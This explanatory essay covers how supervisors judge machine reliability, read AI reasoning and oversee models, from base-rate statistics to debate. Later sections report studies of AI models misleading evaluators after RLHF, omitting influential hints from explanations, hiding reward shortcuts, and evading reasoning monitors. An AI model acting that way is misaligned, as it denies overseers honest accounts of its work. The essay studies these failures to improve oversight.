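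Planting enough errors to change expectations takes a lot of work. To raise the prevalence from 1% to 10%, an office must add one planted case for every ten real ones. To reach 50%, it must add nearly one for each real case, which almost doubles the workload. Planting cases in bursts takes fewer in total, but Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen trials.

Planting errors also distorts the measurement, because people report errors more readily when they encounter more of them. About a quarter of the ratings the experts checked in *EduPanel* were planted errors, so the experts might catch fewer than 44% of errors if only 1% of ratings were wrong. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on cases with the same prevalence as the real work, and giving feedback on a separate set with whatever prevalence improves performance. Measuring at a prevalence of 1%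 would be slow for the benefits office, since an officer would see only 50 frauds in 5,000 files. An officer who caught 44 of them would score 88%, but their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

The best source of planted errors is the machine's own mistakes, which the office can find by investigating a random sample of cases the machine approved. The office would have to keep doing this, since a retrained machine may make different mistakes.

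## Learning from experience how reliable a machine is

Supervisors need to know how often a machine is wrong before they can weigh its output or decide when to overrule it. The developer may supply a figure, but the machine can do worse on the supervisors' own cases than it did in tests, and it can get worse over time, so they also have to learn from experience. An officer who checks 30 of a model's decisions and finds them all correct may be too quick to conclude that the model hardly ever makes mistakes, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance of getting 30 decisions in a row right (0.95³⁰ = 0.21).

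### How many cases it takes

If a machine is wrong at a rate *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets *n* cases in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Unless the run is very short, the answer is close to:

highest plausible error rate = 3 / *n*

If a machine has made n decisions without an error, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 decisions without an error, the error rate could still be about 10%. It takes 300 to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

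Drug researchers use the rule to plan safety studies. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

A clean record is also weak evidence of reliability unless somebody looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched. If a benefits office detects only one in ten of the fraudulent claims it pays, 300 payments with no known fraud are consistent with a fraud rate of up to 10%, compared with 1% if it detected them all.

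The sample has to be much larger if the machine fails only on certain kinds of case. The rule of three applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. Suppose that 2% of requests come from self-employed people, and that the model makes mistakes only on those. A clean run of 300 requests will include about six of them. Six right decisions in a row are consistent with an error rate of up to 39% (for so few cases the equation needs an exact solution). To get the limit for this group down to 1%, the officer needs 300 requests from self-employed people:

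requests needed = 3 / (group's share of requests × error rate to rule out) = 3 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 15,000

At 50 requests a day, that takes 300 working days. An office that already suspects a problem with self-employed claimants can pull 300 of their files at once, but an officer who takes requests as they arrive may never learn that the group matters.

### Expecting too much of small samples

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the probability that ten more people, analysed separately, would also give one. The median answer was 85%. The right answer is about 48%, and only nine psychologists answered between 40% and 60%. The title plays on the law of large numbers, which guarantees that very large samples resemble the population they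 come from, because people seem to believe that small samples do too.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe a researcher who sees four of five infants prefer the same toy and feels fairly sure that infants in general prefer it. An officer who learns the outcomes of five disagreements with a model, and was right in four, may feel just as sure of being the better judge of such cases. But if the officer and the model were equally likely to be right, a split of at least four to one in either direction would occur three times in eight.

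People also tend to look for causes of differences that are due to chance. When the psychologists considered a second study with a weaker result than the first, the most popular response was to look for the cause of the difference. Of the 77 psychologists, 30 chose it, although chance could easily account for the difference. Likewise, an officer who finds two mistakes in one week, both about students, may decide that the model can't handle students. The exact percentages in the original paper deserve some caution, because Peer Community In, a service through which scientists review one another's work, called the paper "shockingly sparse" on its methods when assessing a 2023 plan to replicate it.

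Some mistakes also influence people more than they should, as the experiments on algorithm aversion showed. Correcting a machine may lower people's opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people reviewed images with a system in three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each. Those who gave the system corrective feedback made lower estimates than those who did not, after the researchers controlled for its actual accuracy. The effect was small, but supervisors whose job is to correct a machine may underrate it.

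### Moving half as far as Bayes' rule

In an experiment with 240 Americans, people's opinion of a machine changed only a little after each success or failure, whereas it should swing widely if people read too much into small samples. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the experiment. Each participant did three tasks, in varying orders, with what looked like one AI assistant. It was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer or let the AI do so, then saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the AI would be right next time.

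The researchers compared these estimates with a version of Bayes' rule for learning a success rate. It treats a person's first estimate as if it rested on *n*₀ earlier cases. After the *t*-th new case:

change in estimate = (outcome − old estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

Suppose someone thinks a machine is right 80% of the time and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had seen nine cases. If the machine's first answer is wrong, that answer counts as a tenth case, so the estimate should fall a tenth of the way to zero, or eight points, to 72%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would leave them at 76%. They moved between 0.47 and 0.52 of the correct distance, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent answers.

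To find *n*₀, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. People revised their views about half as far as their own answers implied. Random error in those answers would also push the measured fraction below 1, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could help reconcile findings of too much and too little learning, but it does not fit Biswas's result neatly, since one right or wrong answer is usually weak evidence about a machine's accuracy. Differences between the tasks may matter more than the strength of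 the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman's psychologists made one forecast from a summary, while Biswas's participants adjusted a number they had already given, up to ten times in a row.

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher began the next one three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because they expect people to start afresh with each unrelated task, which seems too strict. The assistant appeared to be the same, and a system that is good at one task is often good at others, so an ideal reasoner who did not know how the researchers had set the accuracy would carry over part of their estimate. The right amount depends on how closely a machine's accuracy in one task predicts its accuracy in another. An office that uses one chatbot to summarise files and calculate payments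 could measure this by testing it on both.

These opinions affected how often participants let the AI answer. Participants did so more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves.

### Has the machine changed?

A long record can hide a recent change in a machine's reliability. Suppose an officer has seen 1,000 decisions, 90% of them right, and the machine then gets six of the next ten right. Its overall record falls only to 89.7%, even though a machine that is right 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of making four or more mistakes in ten decisions. Giving extra weight to recent cases is therefore sensible if the machine might have changed, but a mistake if it never changes.

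How much extra weight to give recent evidence depends on how often the machine changes and how clear the evidence is. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) tested this with 30 people. A computer drew coloured balls from a mostly red urn, which it could swap for a mostly blue one before any of ten draws. Participants knew the chance of a swap and the mix of colours in each urn. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the swap had happened.

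Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a swap is 1% and the urns are 60:40 and 40:60, the ball raises the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 1.5:99, a probability of 1.5%. If the chance is 10% and the urns are 90:10 and 10:90, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. People did not distinguish enough between such situations, overreacting when swaps were rare and the colours were weak evidence, and underreacting when swaps were likely and the colours were strong evidence. *Detecting Regime Shifts*, an earlier study, named this "system neglect" because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it.

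A supervisor can make both errors with the same machine. In a quiet month, a couple of odd results may look like a breakdown. The same results deserve much more attention after the developer has retrained the model, but officers won't know that unless somebody tells them about the retraining.

### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medically trained people notice that an AI is failing. The study describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students and another 40% were junior doctors still working under supervision.

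Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal after receiving an AI's recommendation. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the researchers also showed participants a picture of a different recording from the one they were hearing, as a further sign that something was wrong.

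Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, judging by the first answers of those who classified the recordings alone. So in every block, either the AI or a person alone would have done better. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants rejected 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

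Answering first did not help overall. In the last block it seems to have hurt, since people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so they often gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. With 24 people in each group and one block of ten recordings, the harm could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the benefit the researchers predicted.

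Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said it had.

Participants lost confidence in themselves as the machine got worse. Among those who answered first, confidence in their first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues therefore write that confidence fell faster than trust. But by the end, both had fallen by about the same amount. On five-point scales, average confidence in the final answers went from 3.39 to 3.04, and trust in the AI from 3.40 to 3.03.

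The experiment has other limits. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The effect of the AI's wrong answers in the last block also can't be separated from that of the mismatched pictures. A real system's reliability would seldom collapse within 40 cases, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have more information than a recording provides.

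### Learning without the right answers

Schlicker and colleagues describe no step in which participants learned whether an answer was right, so participants could observe only how often the machine agreed with them. Feedback could have let them spot the decline quickly, because the second block's four mistakes and six right answers are about 22 times as probable from a machine that is right 60% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time.

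Agreement does carry some information. If a person is right with probability *a* and the machine with probability *b*, and their mistakes on a yes-or-no question are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose a participant working alone is right 75% of the time. We would then expect them to agree with the machine on 70% of cases in the first block, 55% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% in the last. Nobody could reliably tell 70% from 55% in ten cases. But the last block would produce seven or eight disagreements, compared with about five for someone who was only guessing.

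However, a disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. If the AI were 96% accurate, it would be right in eight of nine disagreements with this participant. Someone who believed the figure had good reason to accept its answers and doubt their own hearing, at least until there were many disagreements. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they read about and the accuracy they observe, but Schlicker's participants could hardly observe the AI's accuracy.

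With enough cases, people can learn how reliable an adviser is from how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 volunteers which of two boxes contained more dots. The volunteers were right about 71% of the time. Four computer-controlled advisers, two of them 80% accurate and two 60%, each gave advice 100 times. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others never did. Both groups let the better advisers influence them more. When asked how much they trusted each adviser, the group without the tone also tended to favor the better ones, but that difference could have been due to chance.

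Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give an adviser's agreement more weight when they are more confident in their own answers. On questions that a person gets right 95% of the time, the better advisers agree with that person 77% of the time and the worse ones 59%. On questions that the person gets right only 55% of the time, the rates are 53% and 51%, so agreement barely distinguishes better advisers from worse ones. An officer without feedback therefore learns most about a model from the cases the officer finds easy, which may not be the cases where the model's accuracy matters.

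Judging a machine by how often it agrees with you fails when the person and the machine make the same mistakes, because each shared mistake looks like proof that both are right. Lu and Yin (2021) created this situation in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by asking 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. In the first 20 cases, most people felt sure of their answer, but the most common answer was wrong in six. Each participant worked with one of three models. All three were correct in 70% of these cases, but they gave the most common answer in 40%, 70% and 100% of them, respectively.

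Participants then did ten harder cases, in which all three models gave identical advice. People whose model had always given the usual answer thought it more accurate than those whose model had seldom done so, and they followed its advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong. An officer who judges models this way will prefer a model that repeats the officer's mistakes over one that could correct them.

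In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been in the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. That figure then affected how much people relied on the model, and their past agreement with it no longer did. So an office can correct a misleading impression by telling people the model's accuracy, provided the figure applies to its current cases. A model's accuracy on one set of data is an unreliable guide to its accuracy on cases of a different kind, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*.

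### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Offices often cannot calculate such a number, because they do not know which decisions were right. Lu and Yin give college admissions and long-term investments as examples of decisions whose results take years to appear. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

Other results never appear because the decision prevents them, as with the detained defendants in the bail study. A bank likewise cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a bank follows a model that recommends lending to 700 of 1,000 applicants and refusing the other 300. If 35 borrowers default, the bank will see that the model was right about 95% of the 700 borrowers. The table shows two possibilities that the bank cannot tell apart.

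| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Model's accuracy for the 700 borrowers | Model's accuracy for all 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None of 300 | 95% | 96.5% |
| 180 of 300 | 95% | 78.5% |

More experience of this kind does not help. After ten years the bank will have an excellent estimate of how often the model is wrong when it recommends a loan, but still no estimate of how often it is wrong when it recommends refusal. To learn that, the bank has to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept that some will default.

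A benefits office mostly lacks feedback about the claims it wrongly approves. A claimant who is wrongly refused may appeal, but a fraudulent payment that nobody investigates looks the same as an honest one. So officers who approve whatever the model approves will see a long record of apparent successes.

### Counting across an office

Even if an office investigates a random sample of payments, each officer sees only a few of the results. Suppose 50 officers each learn the true outcome of six randomly chosen approvals a month. An officer who sees no errors can rule out only error rates above 39%. If nobody sees an error, the office as a whole has seen 300 correct decisions and can rule out rates above 1%. If the model's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the office should expect 30 errors a month instead of six. A typical officer will go from seeing one error every eight months to seeing one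 about every seven weeks, and may attribute the increase to bad luck.

The office also needs to decide in advance how many errors are too many, since people who have already seen the errors can explain them away. Medical trials do this. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, lists how many serious adverse events should make the researchers consider stopping. They should consider it when there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate is above 4%, assuming all rates are equally likely before any data are collected. Two events in the first 27 patients are enough, or three in the first 44, or ten in the first 177.

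An office could apply the same table to errors in its random sample. Some alerts would be false. A model with an error rate of 2%, half the acceptable level, has about a 10% chance of making at least two errors in the first 27 cases. An alert is therefore a reason to investigate, and the office might wait for stronger evidence before switching the model off.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor their systems for malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many patients and do not work under a treating doctor's time pressure. The experiment did not test this recommendation. The researchers mention tools that track shifts in how common a condition appears to be, which do not need correct diagnoses for comparison. Such a tool would have missed the failure they created, because the AI classified similar shares of the recordings as abnormal in the four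 blocks (60%, 70%, 60% and 50%), although its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. To detect the failure, the hospital would have had to compare at least some of the AI's answers with a reliable diagnosis.

Officers can still notice problems that would take months to show up in a count of outcomes. If an officer sees that the model has read 4 July as 7 April, that one case is enough to predict that it will misread other dates. The office needs to give officers a quick way to report such an error to somebody who can search for similar ones.

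## Following a machine's line of reasoning

Reading a machine's reasons can expose a mistake, such as a misread date, that the answer alone would not show. A language model can write dozens of steps before it answers, and an officer who reads them has to judge whether they support the conclusion. This is harder than it looks, because a long argument can be weak even when each step is strong.

If 20 steps each have a 95% chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the officer would need to be 99.5% sure of each step.

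When the steps are not independent, the calculation has to use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold:

P(all steps hold) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

If an argument has 20 steps that are each 95% likely to be correct, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all of them are correct is 36%. The chance is higher if the steps tend to fail together. All 20 might depend on the model having opened the right claimant's file, in which case the argument is as reliable as a single step, 95%. The chance is lower if the steps tend to fail in different cases. If each step fails in a different 5% of cases, at least one step is wrong in every case. Overconfidence also lowers the chance, since 20 independent steps that seem 95% likely to be correct but are really 90% likely have a 12% chance of all being correct.

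If a model later repairs half of its mistakes, each step leaves a lasting error only 2.5% of the time, and the chance that the whole argument is sound rises from 36% to 60%. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks errors in a model's written reasoning and shows which steps depend on which. A mathematics student used it on a calculation with 97 steps. She found a step that was wrong because of earlier errors, but also several places where the model had corrected itself. Without such repairs, a 97-step argument would have only a 38% chance of being sound, even if each step were 99% likely to be correct.

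A conclusion can still be true when the argument for it fails. An officer who finds a mistake in step 12 should go back to what they would have believed without the argument, not assume the conclusion is false. Suppose the 20-step argument has a 36% chance of holding. If the conclusion would have a 50% chance of being true when the argument fails, it is 68% likely overall. If it would have only a 1% chance, as with fraud in a typical request, the overall likelihood stays close to 36%.

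### Why detailed stories seem likely

People do not naturally multiply probabilities like this. In their best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In their 1983 paper, 85% of participants chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. Judging a combination of claims to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

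Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that "probable" has several meanings in everyday speech, including "plausible" and "supported by evidence", and the description does support the idea that Linda is a feminist. People may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist when it appears next to the option that she is both.

Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of this. When they changed the shorter option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still chose the longer option. They also offered people a bet that did not use the word "probable". They would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times, and participants could win $25 if the sequence they picked appeared. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Even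 so, 65% picked the longer sequence, perhaps because adding another green, the more common colour, made it look more typical of the die.

In one experiment, the error rate fell to about 20% when researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, but asking for counts has not helped in every study. The wording of the problem therefore explains only some of the mistakes.

The fallacy also occurs when nobody sees both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of policy experts how likely it was that, in the following year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would end diplomatic relations with Moscow. The average answer was 4%. Another group considered only the break in relations and put it at 1%. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the combination easier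 to believe.

People overestimate the chance that several simple events will all happen. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of success is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little.

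A benefits officer could make the same mistake with a model's explanation. "The claimant started working for a cousin in March, is paid in cash and hides the money in a second account" may sound more convincing than "the claimant has undeclared income", but it is less likely to be true. The detail is still useful because the officer can look for the second account.

### Checking a proof and checking an argument

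In a valid proof, each step follows with certainty from the earlier ones, so nothing the writer left out can overturn it. A reader can check the steps one at a time, several readers can share the work, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

A person reading a machine's reasoning still has to find any bad step. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained models to write solutions that another model could check, and also to write wrong solutions that the checking model would accept. As training went on, the flaws in the wrong solutions took up smaller parts of the text, and people with limited time found them harder to spot.

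Most of the officer's cases involve an uncertain argument, whose conclusion can be false even if every step is true. The officer has to judge how strongly each fact points to fraud and what the model left out.

Suppose a file contains 30 details, each of which looks odd in 10% of honest requests and 20% of fraudulent ones, independently of the others. If the officer picks three details in advance and all three are odd, each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and together they have a ratio of 8. But a model can search all 30 and report three odd ones whenever it finds them. It will find at least three in 96% of fraudulent requests and 59% of honest ones, so its report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. At a base rate of 1%, an officer who multiplies the three ratios will put the probability of fraud at 7.5%, which is above the 5% that justified a check in the earlier example. The correct figure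 is 1.6%. Everything in the model's report is true, but the officer also needed to know how many details it had searched.

Readers seem to be poor at noticing gaps in a model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who were shown chains of reasoning with planted errors seldom detected omissions. They may have filled in the missing premises themselves, as people do in conversation. Their trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

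### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

An explanation can make people accept more of a machine's answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment with richer displays of an AI's advice, found much the same. The AI was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 68% of its correct advice and overrode 44% of its incorrect advice. With a richer one, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. In signal detection terms, the richer display shifted people's criterion toward accepting advice but hardly changed their sensitivity. The share of right decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. With an AI that was right only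 half the time, there would have been almost no gain. Across all the displays, people would have made more right decisions by always following the AI.

Written reasoning may be more persuasive than other kinds of explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people received suggestions from an AI while making decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Tutors generally followed fewer wrong suggestions than people recruited online, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw written reasoning alone.

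Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In hard mazes, showing the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. In easy mazes, which people could solve with little effort, showing the route made no such difference. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued more generally that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the answer. People also need a reason to check. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance when using them takes less effort than doing the task and people have an incentive to look closely.

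Sources and contradictions can both make a machine's answer easier to check. A reader can look up a claim in its source, and can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong without looking anything up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 308 people on factual questions. Explanations from the model made them rely more on both its right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

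### Showing people the full reasoning

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading the trace helps people judge if the answer is right. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could follow but not solve. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 was right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

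| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The table does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more right ones. They also made as many correct judgements as people who read both sides. Only people who read the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers, and that difference of four percentage points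 could easily be chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The seven-point benefit of showing both sides could easily be chance too.

A confusing reasoning trace may be a useful warning. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. Most commercial models show users a summary instead of the trace, which may hide some of the confusion.

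### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters cannot tell a right answer from one that looks right, the training may reward both.

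*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's work, although the work was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers about passages that they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

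The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing. Its arguments for wrong answers also contradicted themselves less, which removed one of the clues that had helped Kim's participants. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The researchers had based its reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem, which makes the programming result less surprising.

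Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that predicted the ratings did not see the passages at all, so it could only reward answers for being plausible, whether or not they were correct.

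They then repeated one version of the training with the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the predicted ratings rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not all of the difference between the experiments.

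Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, the other version of the training or the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study exaggerated the effect. On this evidence, the 2024 figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, though they may be a better guide to training in which the raters lack the facts. This would happen if an office trained a chatbot on officers' approvals without ever checking whether the approved decisions were right.

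### Reasons that leave out the cause

Whether a proof is sound doesn't depend on how the model found it, but to judge an uncertain argument, a supervisor also needs to know what led the model to its answer. If a model flags a claimant as suspicious because of their postcode but lists three odd details from the file as its reasons, the officer reviewing the claim will misjudge both this case and how the model will treat the next one.

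Researchers test whether a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the hint changes the answer but the explanation does not mention it, the explanation has left out a cause. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran more than 9,000 such tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but acknowledged them when asked directly. Requiring models to report hints made them report some that did not exist, and lowered their accuracy.

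How much a reader learns also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning trace or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the traces. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

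Even a step in the trace may have had no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual steps influenced the model's final answer. When the question contained a hint, most responses had no step that had much influence. Without a hint, wrong answers developed during the reasoning. The reasoning model in the study reached 59% of its wrong answers gradually and 24% through a sudden change, so a supervisor who looks for one decisive mistake will often not find it.

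People cannot easily tell whether an explanation describes how a model reached its answer. Palod's participants rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run in which a model's written reasoning affected its reward. The researchers looked for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning could not affect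 the reward, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

*Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, a review by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning. The review also reports that Argon can often evade such monitoring, but does worse on hard tasks when it does. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on problems that a model can't solve without writing the steps down.

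If a model's reasons never mention a claimant's nationality, that is weak evidence that nationality played no part. An office can test this more directly by changing the nationality in copies of some files and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### Reasoning that a supervisor can check

The officer's task is easier if the model breaks its argument into short claims that the officer can check separately, with a source and a probability for each. Suppose a request is fraudulent only if all three of these claims are true:

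*1. Both requests name the same bank account: 99% (bank record).*

*2. The two claimants are not a couple: 80% (tenancy agreement).*

*3. Neither claimant has told us about the other: 90% (claim notes).*

*All three: 71%.*

Each percentage assumes that the claims above it are true, so the screen can multiply the percentages. The result is below the 75% at which refusal was justified in the earlier example, although the officer might have guessed otherwise because each of the three claims looks likely. The display also shows that the second claim is the one to check first, since confirming it would raise the total to 89%, while confirming the first would raise it only to 72%. If any claim is false, the case for fraud fails.

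None of the experiments described here tested a display like this, though the results with sources and mazes suggest that it would help. Its usefulness depends on the percentages being well calibrated. A model can also present claims selectively, so the screen should show how many details the model examined and the strongest evidence that the request is honest.

Short claims would also give the office more feedback. It rarely learns whether a request it paid was fraudulent, but it can often find out whether two claimants are a couple. It could test the model's calibration by checking a random sample of such claims.

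## Judging between rival arguments made by machines

An officer can check a short claim against a bank record, but some of what machines produce is too hard for supervisors to check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. The British government's AI Security Institute defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI for the intended behaviour, even when people can't efficiently judge it. One proposal is to have a second machine argue against the first and let a person decide which is right.

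### The policy to beat

A supervisor who knows less than the machine can accept all its answers. If the machine is right 75% of the time, the supervisor will be too, without any effort.

Suppose that every question has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The machine is right with probability *q*, and the supervisor rejects a share *x* of its wrong answers and a share *y* of its right ones. Checking beats accepting everything when the corrected mistakes outnumber the new ones:

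(1 − *q*) × *x* > *q* × *y*, or *x* / *y* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

When a question has two possible answers and the machine is right 75% of the time, a supervisor can improve on its accuracy only by being more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the supervisor must be more than 19 times as likely. Questions with more possible answers are harder, because a supervisor who rejects a wrong answer may then choose another wrong one.

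### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue in front of a person:

1. Two AI agents, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
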